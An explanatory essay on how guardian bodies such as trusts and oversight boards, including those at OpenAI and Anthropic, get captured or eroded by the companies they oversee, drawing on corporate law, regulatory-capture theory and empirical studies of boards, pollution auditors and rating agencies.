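# Capture and Erosion of Guardian Bodies by the Companies They Oversee

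## What is a guardian body, and when has it been captured?

A guardian body is a board, trust, foundation or committee that holds powers over a company and exists for some purpose other than profit for the company's owners. Some newspapers have had one for generations, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have them now. The founders of a guardian body usually want it to protect absent parties, meaning people who are affected by the company but cannot vote, bargain or sue within it, including people not yet born. Guardian bodies often weaken, either because they come to serve the company they oversee or because they lose their powers while their members still want to use them. Both happen largely through ordinary company law procedures.

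### How a company is governed

Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires the managers, the executives who run the business from day to day (including any founder who holds an executive post). Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI and many other large American companies, sets out this arrangement in statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders meet every year to elect directors and, unless the company has arranged otherwise, cast one vote per share. Under the Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason.

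Directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and courts give them wide discretion. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on Delaware's website, explains that under the "business judgment rule," a court will not reopen a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest in it and they make it carefully and in good faith. Directors also depend on managers for much of what they know. The law protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, though courts expect directors to read those reports critically.

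The charter, which the company files with the state, is the main document that sets out who may do what. Bylaws cover internal procedure, such as the number of directors, and contracts add promises that bind only those who sign them. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* rules, a charter may define and limit the powers of directors and shareholders, and may require larger votes than the statute does. It can also let one class of shares elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore give a guardian power by issuing it a special share, with little or no monetary value, that carries the right to elect directors or block a sale.

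However, a teaching text on Open Casebook warns that a charter is not a "forever" contract, because the board can propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the shares can approve it. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* adds two limits. A class of shares gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its rights. And if a charter demands a supermajority (a threshold above one half, such as 85% of votes), only the same supermajority can remove that demand. A guardian with its own class of share therefore starts with some protection, unless the charter also contains an override, which lets owners or others change or end the guardian's powers without its consent.

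### The public benefit corporation

Some companies try to protect outsiders by changing their directors' duties. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. However, this structure doesn't give outsiders anyone who can hold the directors to that duty.

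The reason is that, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director owes no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, so a neighbour, a user or a future citizen has no legal standing to bring the claim. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock.

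If a shareholder does get to court, the standard is lenient toward directors. They meet it if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The company must report on its public benefit only once every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. The form legally protects a board that wants to give up profit for the public's sake, but an unwilling board will rarely have to do so. The shareholders who could force it to have their own money at stake.

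### Four kinds of guardian

A guardian is meant to fill that gap with people whose job is to care about the purpose. Guardians vary widely in what they can do, and the simplest way to sort them is by their strongest power.

Some guardian bodies own the company they oversee. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* (2026) gives the example of the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. An owner can replace the whole board. Other guardians elect directors without owning most of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI's stock but appoints every member of the company's board, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also elects directors. Such guardians act indirectly, through directors who owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

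A guardian with a veto can stop certain decisions but cannot initiate action, and it must learn of a decision in time to stop it. One example is the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which, according to Ebrahim, may have the power to halt a product's release. Finally, some guardians can only advise. Meta's Oversight Board does this on general policy, where the company may decline its recommendations, although its rulings on individual posts are binding. An adviser whom the company ignores can do little except go public or resign.

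Managers gain more by winning over a guardian that has more power, so this is not a ranking from safe to unsafe.

### Capture, erosion and honest persuasion

Capture means that a guardian body keeps its powers but comes to use them for the companies it oversees. Erosion means that it loses powers, members, money or information, whatever its intentions. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's suffered erosion when they lost their places on the ice-cream maker's board. If they had stayed and approved whatever the parent company asked, they would have been captured. The two problems need different remedies, because new legal powers will help a guardian that has lost its old ones but not one that has been captured. Erosion can also lead to capture, as when a company pushes out stubborn members and fills their seats with friendly ones.

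When managers honestly persuade a guardian to change its mind with good arguments and evidence, that is neither capture nor erosion. From outside, it can look exactly like capture, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from telling the two apart. Scholars of government regulation have worked on the same problem for more than half a century.

The classic account of regulatory capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, though the article never uses that phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, whereas economists had tended to think that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Industries want things that only the state can supply, above all barriers against new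 competitors. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler argues that voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make learning about the policy worth the effort, even when it affects millions of people. The few firms that profit will pay for campaigns, lobbyists and jobs. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore faces determined opposition from all ten and gets very little gratitude in return.

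Some of Stigler's evidence, drawn from trucking rules, is striking. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across 48 states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were too long for trucks to compete much, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter on six-wheel trucks. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but called those results "not robust". This is thin support for a claim about regulation in general, and a fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness.

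The closing advice in Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" has lasted better. Critics of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and later trucking, kept complaining that it favoured the railways. Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners. He argued that getting a different commission required changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. The same applies to a private guardian body. Its members' characters matter, but so does who picks them, pays them and can end their terms.

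### A stricter test

Stigler held that one should deduce the true purpose of a regulation from its effects, by finding out who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regard this as the root of a bad habit. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds, and an industry may benefit by accident, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. They reserve the word for regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

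- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss's best illustration is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission met the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture. They doubt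 that even the airline regulators, perhaps the best-documented American case, fully meet the third requirement.

They accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the good a regulator does but leaves the public better off than with no regulator, while strong capture leaves it worse off. A weakly captured guardian may likewise be worth keeping, but a strongly captured one can be worse than none because, as Olney argued, its existence reassures people and reduces pressure for stronger rules.

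The requirement of intent is most open to dispute. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines American bank regulators before 2007, who had repeatedly loosened rules in the banks' favour, often over loud objections. Capture was still hard to prove, because a bad outcome does not show that a policy was bad given what people knew at the time, and there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Kwak accepts influence through argument and evidence but worries about other channels. According to a summary of Kwak's work in ProMarket, regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people in their social circle. A regulator influenced in this way can be sincere. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that the firms intended the effect. The harm to a guardian's beneficiaries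 is the same either way, so it seems better to ask separately whether the guardian has come to serve the managers and whether the managers made that happen.

With that adjustment, the test applies fairly well to private guardians. "The public interest" is hard to define, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statute instead. For a private guardian, one can use its written purpose. One then looks for decisions that moved away from that purpose and towards what managers or investors wanted, and for steps the company took to cause the move, such as replacing a member or withholding a report. This is harder than with a public agency because a purpose as broad as the benefit of humanity is compatible with almost any decision, and because private guardians often deliberate in secret. By contrast, when an American bank regulator proposed new rules in 2003, it received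 more than 2,700 comment letters, which Kwak could use to show who had opposed them.

A guardian's agreement with managers is very weak evidence of capture by itself, because a guardian that chose the directors well should agree with them often. A veto that has never been used may mean that the guardian is failing, or that it is working so well that managers don't propose anything it would block. The informative cases are those where the purpose clearly conflicted with the company's commercial interest and the guardian knew it.

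### Why absent parties make it easier

In Stigler's account, voters lose because each has little at stake and organising is hard. A compact group of producers will out-organise scattered consumers, according to ProMarket (2021), an argument that goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. The outcome is different when the people on the other side can organise. Of the occupations Stigler studied, only veterinarians had a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license veterinarians.

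Absent parties, such as people not yet born, are worse placed than Stigler's consumers, who could at least vote. They cannot complain that a guardian has gone soft, take their custom elsewhere, vote its members out, or thank a member who held firm. Managers are present, and may have reappointment, fees and esteem to offer. A guardian will quickly hear from a chief executive it has annoyed, but probably never from the future people it has failed. The imbalance is likely to be even greater in AI, where fast innovation, concentrated resources and information asymmetry make capture more likely, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues of public regulators. Information asymmetry here means that managers know things the overseer does not, and can choose what to pass on.

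Companies can weaken a guardian body in four ways. Managers can influence who sits on it. The company can pay its members or fund its work, which lets the company threaten to withdraw the money. Managers can decide what the body learns and when. Owners, sometimes with the managers' help, can rewrite its powers.

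## What changes when managers help choose their overseers?

Influence over appointments is the best measured of the four routes, because every listed company has a board and researchers can track who joined it, when, and under which chief executive. Private guardian bodies are too few and too secretive for that kind of study, so the evidence comes from ordinary company boards, which protect shareholders rather than absent parties.

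### Why success weakens oversight

Shareholders formally elect directors, but they nearly always approve the candidates the board puts to them, and the chief executive usually has some say over that list. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how such a board can ever be an effective monitor. Their answer is a model of bargaining. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, set out its stages:

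1. The company has a first period of results under its current chief executive.
2. The directors use those results to revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability.
3. They either dismiss the chief executive and hire a replacement, or negotiate with the chief executive over salary and over who will join the board.
4. They decide whether to pay for one more piece of evidence about the ability of whoever now has the job. The more independent they are, the more likely they are to pay for it.
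5. If the evidence is bad, they can replace that person.
6. The company earns its final profits, which are higher on average when the person in charge is abler.

No contract can make up for losing the enjoyment the chief executive gets from the job, and the extra evidence in stage four can only increase the risk of losing it. The chief executive therefore wants directors who will not look for that evidence. Whether the directors agree depends on the first set of results. A chief executive who has done well can ask for a lot, because a replacement would probably be worse. One who has done badly has no bargaining power and may be dismissed.

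Directors could pay a successful chief executive more, but in the model they give up some independence first. Any board thinks its current level of independence is about right, so a small change does it little harm, whereas an extra dollar of salary costs it a full dollar. Suppose that moving independence by *x* from the board's preferred level reduces the board's payoff by *x*². A move of 0.1 then reduces the payoff by 0.01, while a salary increase of 0.1 reduces it by 0.1.

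The model contains only one round of bargaining. Over several rounds, the concessions could add up, because the new, slightly less independent board would also think its own level of independence was about right and would start the next negotiation from there.

Monitoring a successful chief executive less closely is not necessarily a failure of oversight. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017) points out that heavy monitoring can stop managers from making quick, good decisions, and that in theory a board should watch a talented and well-matched chief executive less closely. Another check on somebody who has already proved able is also less likely to change the board's mind, so shareholders might want lighter monitoring. The argument is much weaker for a guardian body, because high profits are evidence that a chief executive is good for shareholders but little evidence of how the company treats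 absent parties. Some companies earn more by putting those parties at risk, so a few years of good revenue do not justify a guardian relaxing its oversight.

The model's predictions have held up moderately well. Boone and colleagues, as described by Adams and colleagues, found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Baker and Gompers also found less independent boards under more powerful chief executives, but no reliable effect of time in office. The longest test is Graham, Kim and Leary's *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2020), which follows companies from 1920 to 2011. Independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and then declined, and it declined faster after good performance, as the model predicts. But the decline was small, and boards' tendency to stay as they were mattered much more. Share prices also rose when powerful chief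 executives died in office, which is hard to explain if boards had given them power only because they deserved it.

Other evidence suggests that each explanation is true of different companies. *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO chair duality* (2021) examines what happened after companies also made their chief executive chair of the board. Share performance did not change at first but declined in the long run. The decline occurred only in companies where the board had less to learn about the chief executive's ability and where managers had more room to serve themselves.

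### Evidence from company boards

Until 2002, the chief executive of a listed American company could sit on the committee that nominated directors. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) counted chief executives as involved in selection if they sat on this committee or if the company had no such committee. In American data from 1994 to 1996, companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with a conflict of interest. The share price also reacted less favourably when these companies appointed an independent director than when other companies did. According to an earlier version of the paper, these independent directors were also more likely to sit on many other boards, and so presumably had less time for this one.

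These findings don't prove that the chief executive's involvement caused the weaker appointments. A chief executive's power may explain both the committee seat and the friendly directors, in which case taking away the seat would change little. The share price result is the most interesting because it compares directors who all meet the same definition of independence. Investors seem to have valued these directors less when the chief executive had helped pick them, although they may also have been reacting to what the appointment revealed about the chief executive's power.

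In 2002 the two main American stock exchanges adopted rules that took chief executives off nominating committees and required most directors to be independent. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that the proportion of companies with an involved chief executive, by Shivdasani and Yermack's definition, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. Taking chief executives off these committees did not solve the whole problem.

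Coles and colleagues therefore used a different measure, co-option, which is the share of a board's members who joined after the chief executive took office. Their data cover about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, or roughly 18,000 company-years. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted. Co-option rose the longer a chief executive stayed, while the share of independent directors hardly changed. Graham and his co-authors may have found such a small decline in independence because departing directors were replaced by others who also counted as independent.

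The main comparison is between boards with average co-option and boards one standard deviation above it, a difference of 32 percentage points, or about three seats on a board of ten. On the more co-opted boards:

- the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's forced departure was weaker by almost two-thirds;
- the chief executive's pay was 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, with no closer link between pay and performance;
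- the company invested about 3% more in physical assets, which might mean empire-building or might not.

Among directors who had joined under the current chief executive, the independent ones were no better at monitoring than the others. Independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived were associated with stronger monitoring on every measure. The overall share of independent directors explained very little about how well boards monitored.

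Coles and colleagues found that chief executives' departures followed share returns less closely on co-opted boards. They could not observe who had been fired, so they counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60. They did not find that chief executives with co-opted boards were safer overall. In the same regressions, higher co-option was associated with more of these departures, though part of that may be arithmetic, since co-option rises with each year in office and a departure always comes at the end.

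Coles and colleagues used the 2002 rules as a natural experiment to better test whether co-option causes these effects. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint some, and every new appointee counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. Co-option therefore rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's bargaining power. The researchers compared these companies with ones that already complied, to subtract the effects of other reforms of the time. The effect on pay remained clear. The effect on departures kept its direction but became statistically weak, and the effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from zero.

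This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it depends on the other reforms having affected both groups of companies in the same way. That is a strong assumption, because the companies that had to change already had unusually dependent boards. Co-option probably raises managers' pay and may weaken the board's response to failure.

Both studies can only infer a director's leanings from the circumstances of the appointment. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied sell-side analysts who later joined the board of a company they had covered. These analysts work for brokerages and publish advice on whether to buy a company's shares, so their opinions were already on record. Of the recommendations by analysts who got such a seat, 82.0% had been "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for other analysts. The appointed analysts had also been relatively poor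 at their jobs, so companies probably did not choose them for their insight.

The analysts gave their opinions before they joined the board, so serving on it cannot have produced those opinions. An analyst might have written favorably about a company to get a seat, but that is hardly more reassuring. The evidence is limited because former analysts are a small and unusual group of directors, and their earlier recommendations show only whom companies picked, not how those people behaved afterwards.

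The newest and most direct evidence on who proposes directors comes from disclosures that American companies have had to make since 2003 about who recommended each new independent director. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) found these disclosures for only 5,590 of the 20,746 directors it examined who joined boards between 2010 and 2019. Search firms had recommended 42% of the 5,590, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%, even though managers had left the nominating committees several years earlier. Ferri and colleagues think the true figure for executives is higher, since companies have a reason not to disclose such cases.

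Chief executives' candidates were more common where the chief executive was powerful, such as when the chief executive also chaired the board. Once appointed, these candidates received more opposing votes from shareholders, which Ferri and colleagues interpret as a sign that they sided with management. The researchers say their study cannot establish cause, and the missing disclosures are a serious gap.

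Their paper also describes how, in 2011, Hewlett-Packard's board let its new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a special committee to find directors. The committee chose four people with professional ties to him. Investors and the firms that advise them on voting were highly critical.

### How much a veto is worth

Modest influence over each seat can matter a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose a guardian body has five seats and decides by majority, and half the possible members are strict and half are lenient. If managers have no influence, each appointee is strict with probability 1/2, and the chance that at least three are strict is 50%.

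Now let managers block half of the strict candidates, after which somebody draws another name. In any one draw there is a 1/4 chance of a strict candidate who gets through, a 1/4 chance of a strict candidate whom managers block, and a 1/2 chance of a lenient one. Only a strict candidate who gets through or a lenient one ends the search, so the chance that the seat goes to a strict member is 1/4 divided by 3/4, which is 1/3. The chance of three, four or five strict members is then

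10 × (1/3)³ × (2/3)² + 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 51/243,

or about 21%. Managers have changed each appointment by only one-sixth, but have more than halved the chance of a strict majority.

| How the seats are filled | Chance that an appointee is strict | Chance of a strict majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five seats, no blocking | 1/2 | 50% |
| Five seats, managers block half of the strict candidates | 1/3 | 21% |
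| The same, but with nine seats | 1/3 | 14% |
| Five seats, managers can block only one candidate per seat but always recognise a strict one | 1/4 | 10% |
| Five seats, managers block half of the strict candidates for two seats and none for the other three | 1/3 or 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Five seats, managers block half of the strict candidates, but two-thirds of the pool is strict | 1/2 | 50% |

Adding seats makes it more likely that the majority will reflect the bias in each appointment, so a larger body is no protection. Limiting managers to one objection per seat doesn't help much either if they are good judges of character. Keeping some seats outside their influence and drawing from a stricter pool both help, though the pool needs twice as many strict candidates as lenient ones just to cancel the effect of the managers' objections.

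The example assumes that people are either strict or lenient and stay that way, that the pool is large, that managers never block a lenient candidate by mistake, and that each seat is filled independently. In practice, managers will misjudge some candidates, and members may become stricter or more lenient over time. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, since one search often fills several seats and sitting members influence who comes next. This makes a body more likely to be strict or lenient as a whole.

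All five members may meet every formal test of independence, and the candidates whom managers blocked will not appear in any public record.

### Do managers choose better?

Letting managers help choose their overseers can improve the choice, because managers know the business and may know which outsiders understand it. A guardian body that can't follow a technical argument is easy to mislead, however strict its members are. A good candidate may also be more willing to serve if the chief executive asks.

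Some theory also supports the idea that a company can do better with a weaker board. Adams and colleagues discuss a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a chief executive who expects a strong board to push down his or her pay by threatening dismissal has less reason to put effort into the company. Coles and colleagues also mention preliminary results in which market value rose with co-option at companies that depend on skills specific to the company. They did not publish the details because they thought the analysis was not yet ready.

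However, if managers' knowledge generally improved selection, their candidates should look better than other people's. Ferri and colleagues found little evidence that they do. Directors whom executives had recommended more often came from far outside the board's existing circle, which is a point in the executives' favour. But compared with directors whom independent directors had recommended, they had no more executive experience, less board experience and smaller networks, and share prices responded no better to their appointment. The data may miss some qualities that a chief executive can recognise, such as technical judgment.

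A guardian can get much of the benefit of consulting managers without giving them a veto. It can draw up its own shortlist, then ask managers to put in writing what they know about the people on it. The guardian can check an objection such as "this person misunderstood our accounts at her last company" and ignore it if it is wrong. Letting managers suggest candidates as well will do less harm if the guardian always compares those candidates with others from elsewhere.

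### Appointment rules and their costs

The most obvious way to keep managers out of the selection is a self-perpetuating body, whose sitting members choose their successors. But the founders, who are often managers themselves, usually choose the first members. Anthropic, for example, picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Self-perpetuation tends to preserve the founders' choice, because people recommend people they know. In Ferri and colleagues' data, 42% of the directors whom independent directors had recommended already had a direct connection to someone on the board. If the majority of a guardian always appoints people like itself, the odds at its founding become permanent, whether they were 50% or 21%, and nobody outside has the power to correct a bad start.

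Outside nominators, such as a university, a professional association or a search firm, can break that circle. Search firms seem to look beyond the board's own contacts, since only 26% of the directors they recommended had a direct connection to the board. But in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive. Search firms also have a reason to please clients who might hire them again. An outside institution without that incentive may know too little about the company to choose well, or may have aims of its own, and someone must still choose the institution. Outside nominations to a guardian must also be separate from appointments to the company's own board, or the same people can end up on both, as they largely have at OpenAI.

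Staggered terms slow capture, but they don't prevent it if managers influence every appointment. If one of five seats comes up each year, replacing a majority takes three years, which gives the remaining members time to notice and object. However, a lenient majority is equally hard to replace. Some finance researchers treat staggered terms on ordinary boards as a sign that managers have entrenched themselves, because shareholders cannot vote the whole board out at once.

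Of these rules, term limits have the most mixed effects. The argument for them is that members grow close to managers over the years and find it harder to press them for answers. A single non-renewable term also removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. Adams and colleagues describe a model of this temptation by Warther, in which a director who voices doubts about the chief executive risks losing their seat if most of the other directors disagree.

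Term limits create vacancies, and each vacancy gives managers another chance to influence who fills it. Under a nine-year limit, a chief executive who has been in office for more than nine years will face a body whose members all joined during his or her tenure. In the sample that Coles and colleagues studied, the average chief executive had already served about eight. The limit also removes the members who predate the chief executive, and the presence of such directors was associated with the strongest monitoring. A nine-year limit has already removed some of Ben & Jerry's longest-serving independent directors. There is also little evidence that long service in itself makes directors lenient. Coles and colleagues found that directors' average time on the board had no effect on how closely chief executives' departures followed performance, and boards with longer-serving directors paid the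 chief executive less, if anything. Term limits therefore make sense mainly where managers have no influence over who fills the vacancies.

Disclosure is easier than any of these. Ferri and colleagues want American companies to publish a yearly table showing who recommended each director, and want the regulator to check it. A guardian body could publish the same table for its own members and add how many candidates managers had objected to, without naming them. Researchers who study company boards see only the people who got seats, but for a guardian body, the number of people managers kept out may be more useful to know.

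## Does being paid by the company make an overseer lenient?

Even a guardian body whose members do not owe their seats to the company's managers needs money for staff, experts and its members' time, and the company is the obvious source. The best evidence on how company funding affects an overseer comes from audits of factory pollution in western India, where researchers changed how auditors were paid and then checked their reports.

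### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant in the later experiment hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and send the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

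The system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial of a different system, starting in 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random draw put about half of them under new rules:

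- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

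The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the same engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

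The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the fall at 28%. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

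Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Differences in character between auditors can't explain that gap, so replacing lenient auditors with stricter ones would not have been enough.

However, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. There were too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, and the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant will choose somebody lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but the plant sets the fee, it can offer more for a good report. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues have some separate evidence on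 the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when it began. But every treated plant got the bonus at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

Gujarat adopted a version of the reform across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and each plant pays a fixed price for its audit. Polluters still pay, but they can no longer choose the auditor or change the price. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The trial did not test Gujarat's exact version, but the reasoning behind it seems right, because company money does the most harm when managers can see what an overseer does before deciding whether to keep paying.

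A private guardian body could copy most of this, but not the repeat checks. Those work because a second engineer can measure the pollution again ten days later and find the correct reading. No measurement can show whether a trust was right to approve the sale of a newspaper or the release of an AI model, so the trustees' pay can't be docked for a wrong answer.

### Bond ratings

Rating bonds is closer to a guardian's work, because a rating is a judgment about the future. Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. For about four years, then, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

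While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy can't easily explain this, because they would have affected Moody's ratings too. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, either because they probably brought in higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

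*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a later study of the same change, found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and quicker to do so, once they charged issuers. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too pessimistic. A company that pays for its rating may also share more information with the agency. That would matter most for weaker bonds, where the agency is also most tempted to inflate ratings. The link with higher fees is harder to explain this way. Both studies may be right, in which case payment by the company made ratings better informed but slightly too generous.

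The other possible payers aren't neutral either. Investors who already hold a bond benefit if others think well of it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants who rated companies for investors leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when the company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the result.

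### Bias in people who mean to be honest

Unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a pollution reading, most professionals with a conflict of interest don't realize that it is biasing their judgment, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They reviewed psychological research after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and called this process "moral seduction".

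In the experiments they cite, people who would gain from a conclusion gave more weight to evidence for it and looked harder for faults in the evidence against it, even when they were trying to be fair. People were also more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a problem for auditors, who mostly approve accounts that managers have prepared, and equally for a guardian body that spends its meetings approving or rejecting managers' proposals.

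Moore and colleagues suggest that a scandal can then build up over several years:

1. An auditor lets a doubtful accounting practice pass because it is only just within the rules.
2. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong.
3. The auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit.
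4. By the fourth year, auditor and client are hiding what they did.

This is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and they did not test it. But the incentives they describe are real. An auditor who objects will certainly upset a client now and may lose the fee, while staying quiet carries only some chance of disgrace, perhaps years later. A guardian faces the same incentives, except that absent parties are even less likely than shareholders to find out.

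Evidence from auditing is more mixed than the laboratory evidence. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but Moore and colleagues found only indirect evidence that the fear of dismissal makes audits worse. Researchers also disagreed about the effect of consulting fees, although by 1999 the major accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* tested the theory by giving eighty experienced auditors a hypothetical case. The auditors were reluctant to publish a warning about a struggling client because they feared it would put the client out of business, which the researchers judged to be unintentional bias. That fear has little to do with fees, and an overseer with an independent income could share it.

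If much of the bias is unconscious, members' assurances that money does not affect them are very weak evidence. In 2000 a leading accountant told the American securities regulator that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and probably believed it. Codes of conduct and penalties mainly deter people who know they are doing wrong, so changing who can reward the overseer is more useful. An internal standards group won't keep overseers honest if it has no power. Arthur Andersen had such a group for its auditors, and the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

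### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now called Meta, tried to solve the problem by paying in advance. In 2018, when public trust in the company was very low, it announced an outside board to review its decisions on removing posts. Facebook chose the four original co-chairs itself, then worked with them to choose the other sixteen of the first twenty members, who were all announced in May 2020. Later members have mostly come through the board's own selection process. The company also appointed the first trustees of a separate trust, which holds the money and formally appoints members. The charter bars the trustees from removing a member because of a ruling.

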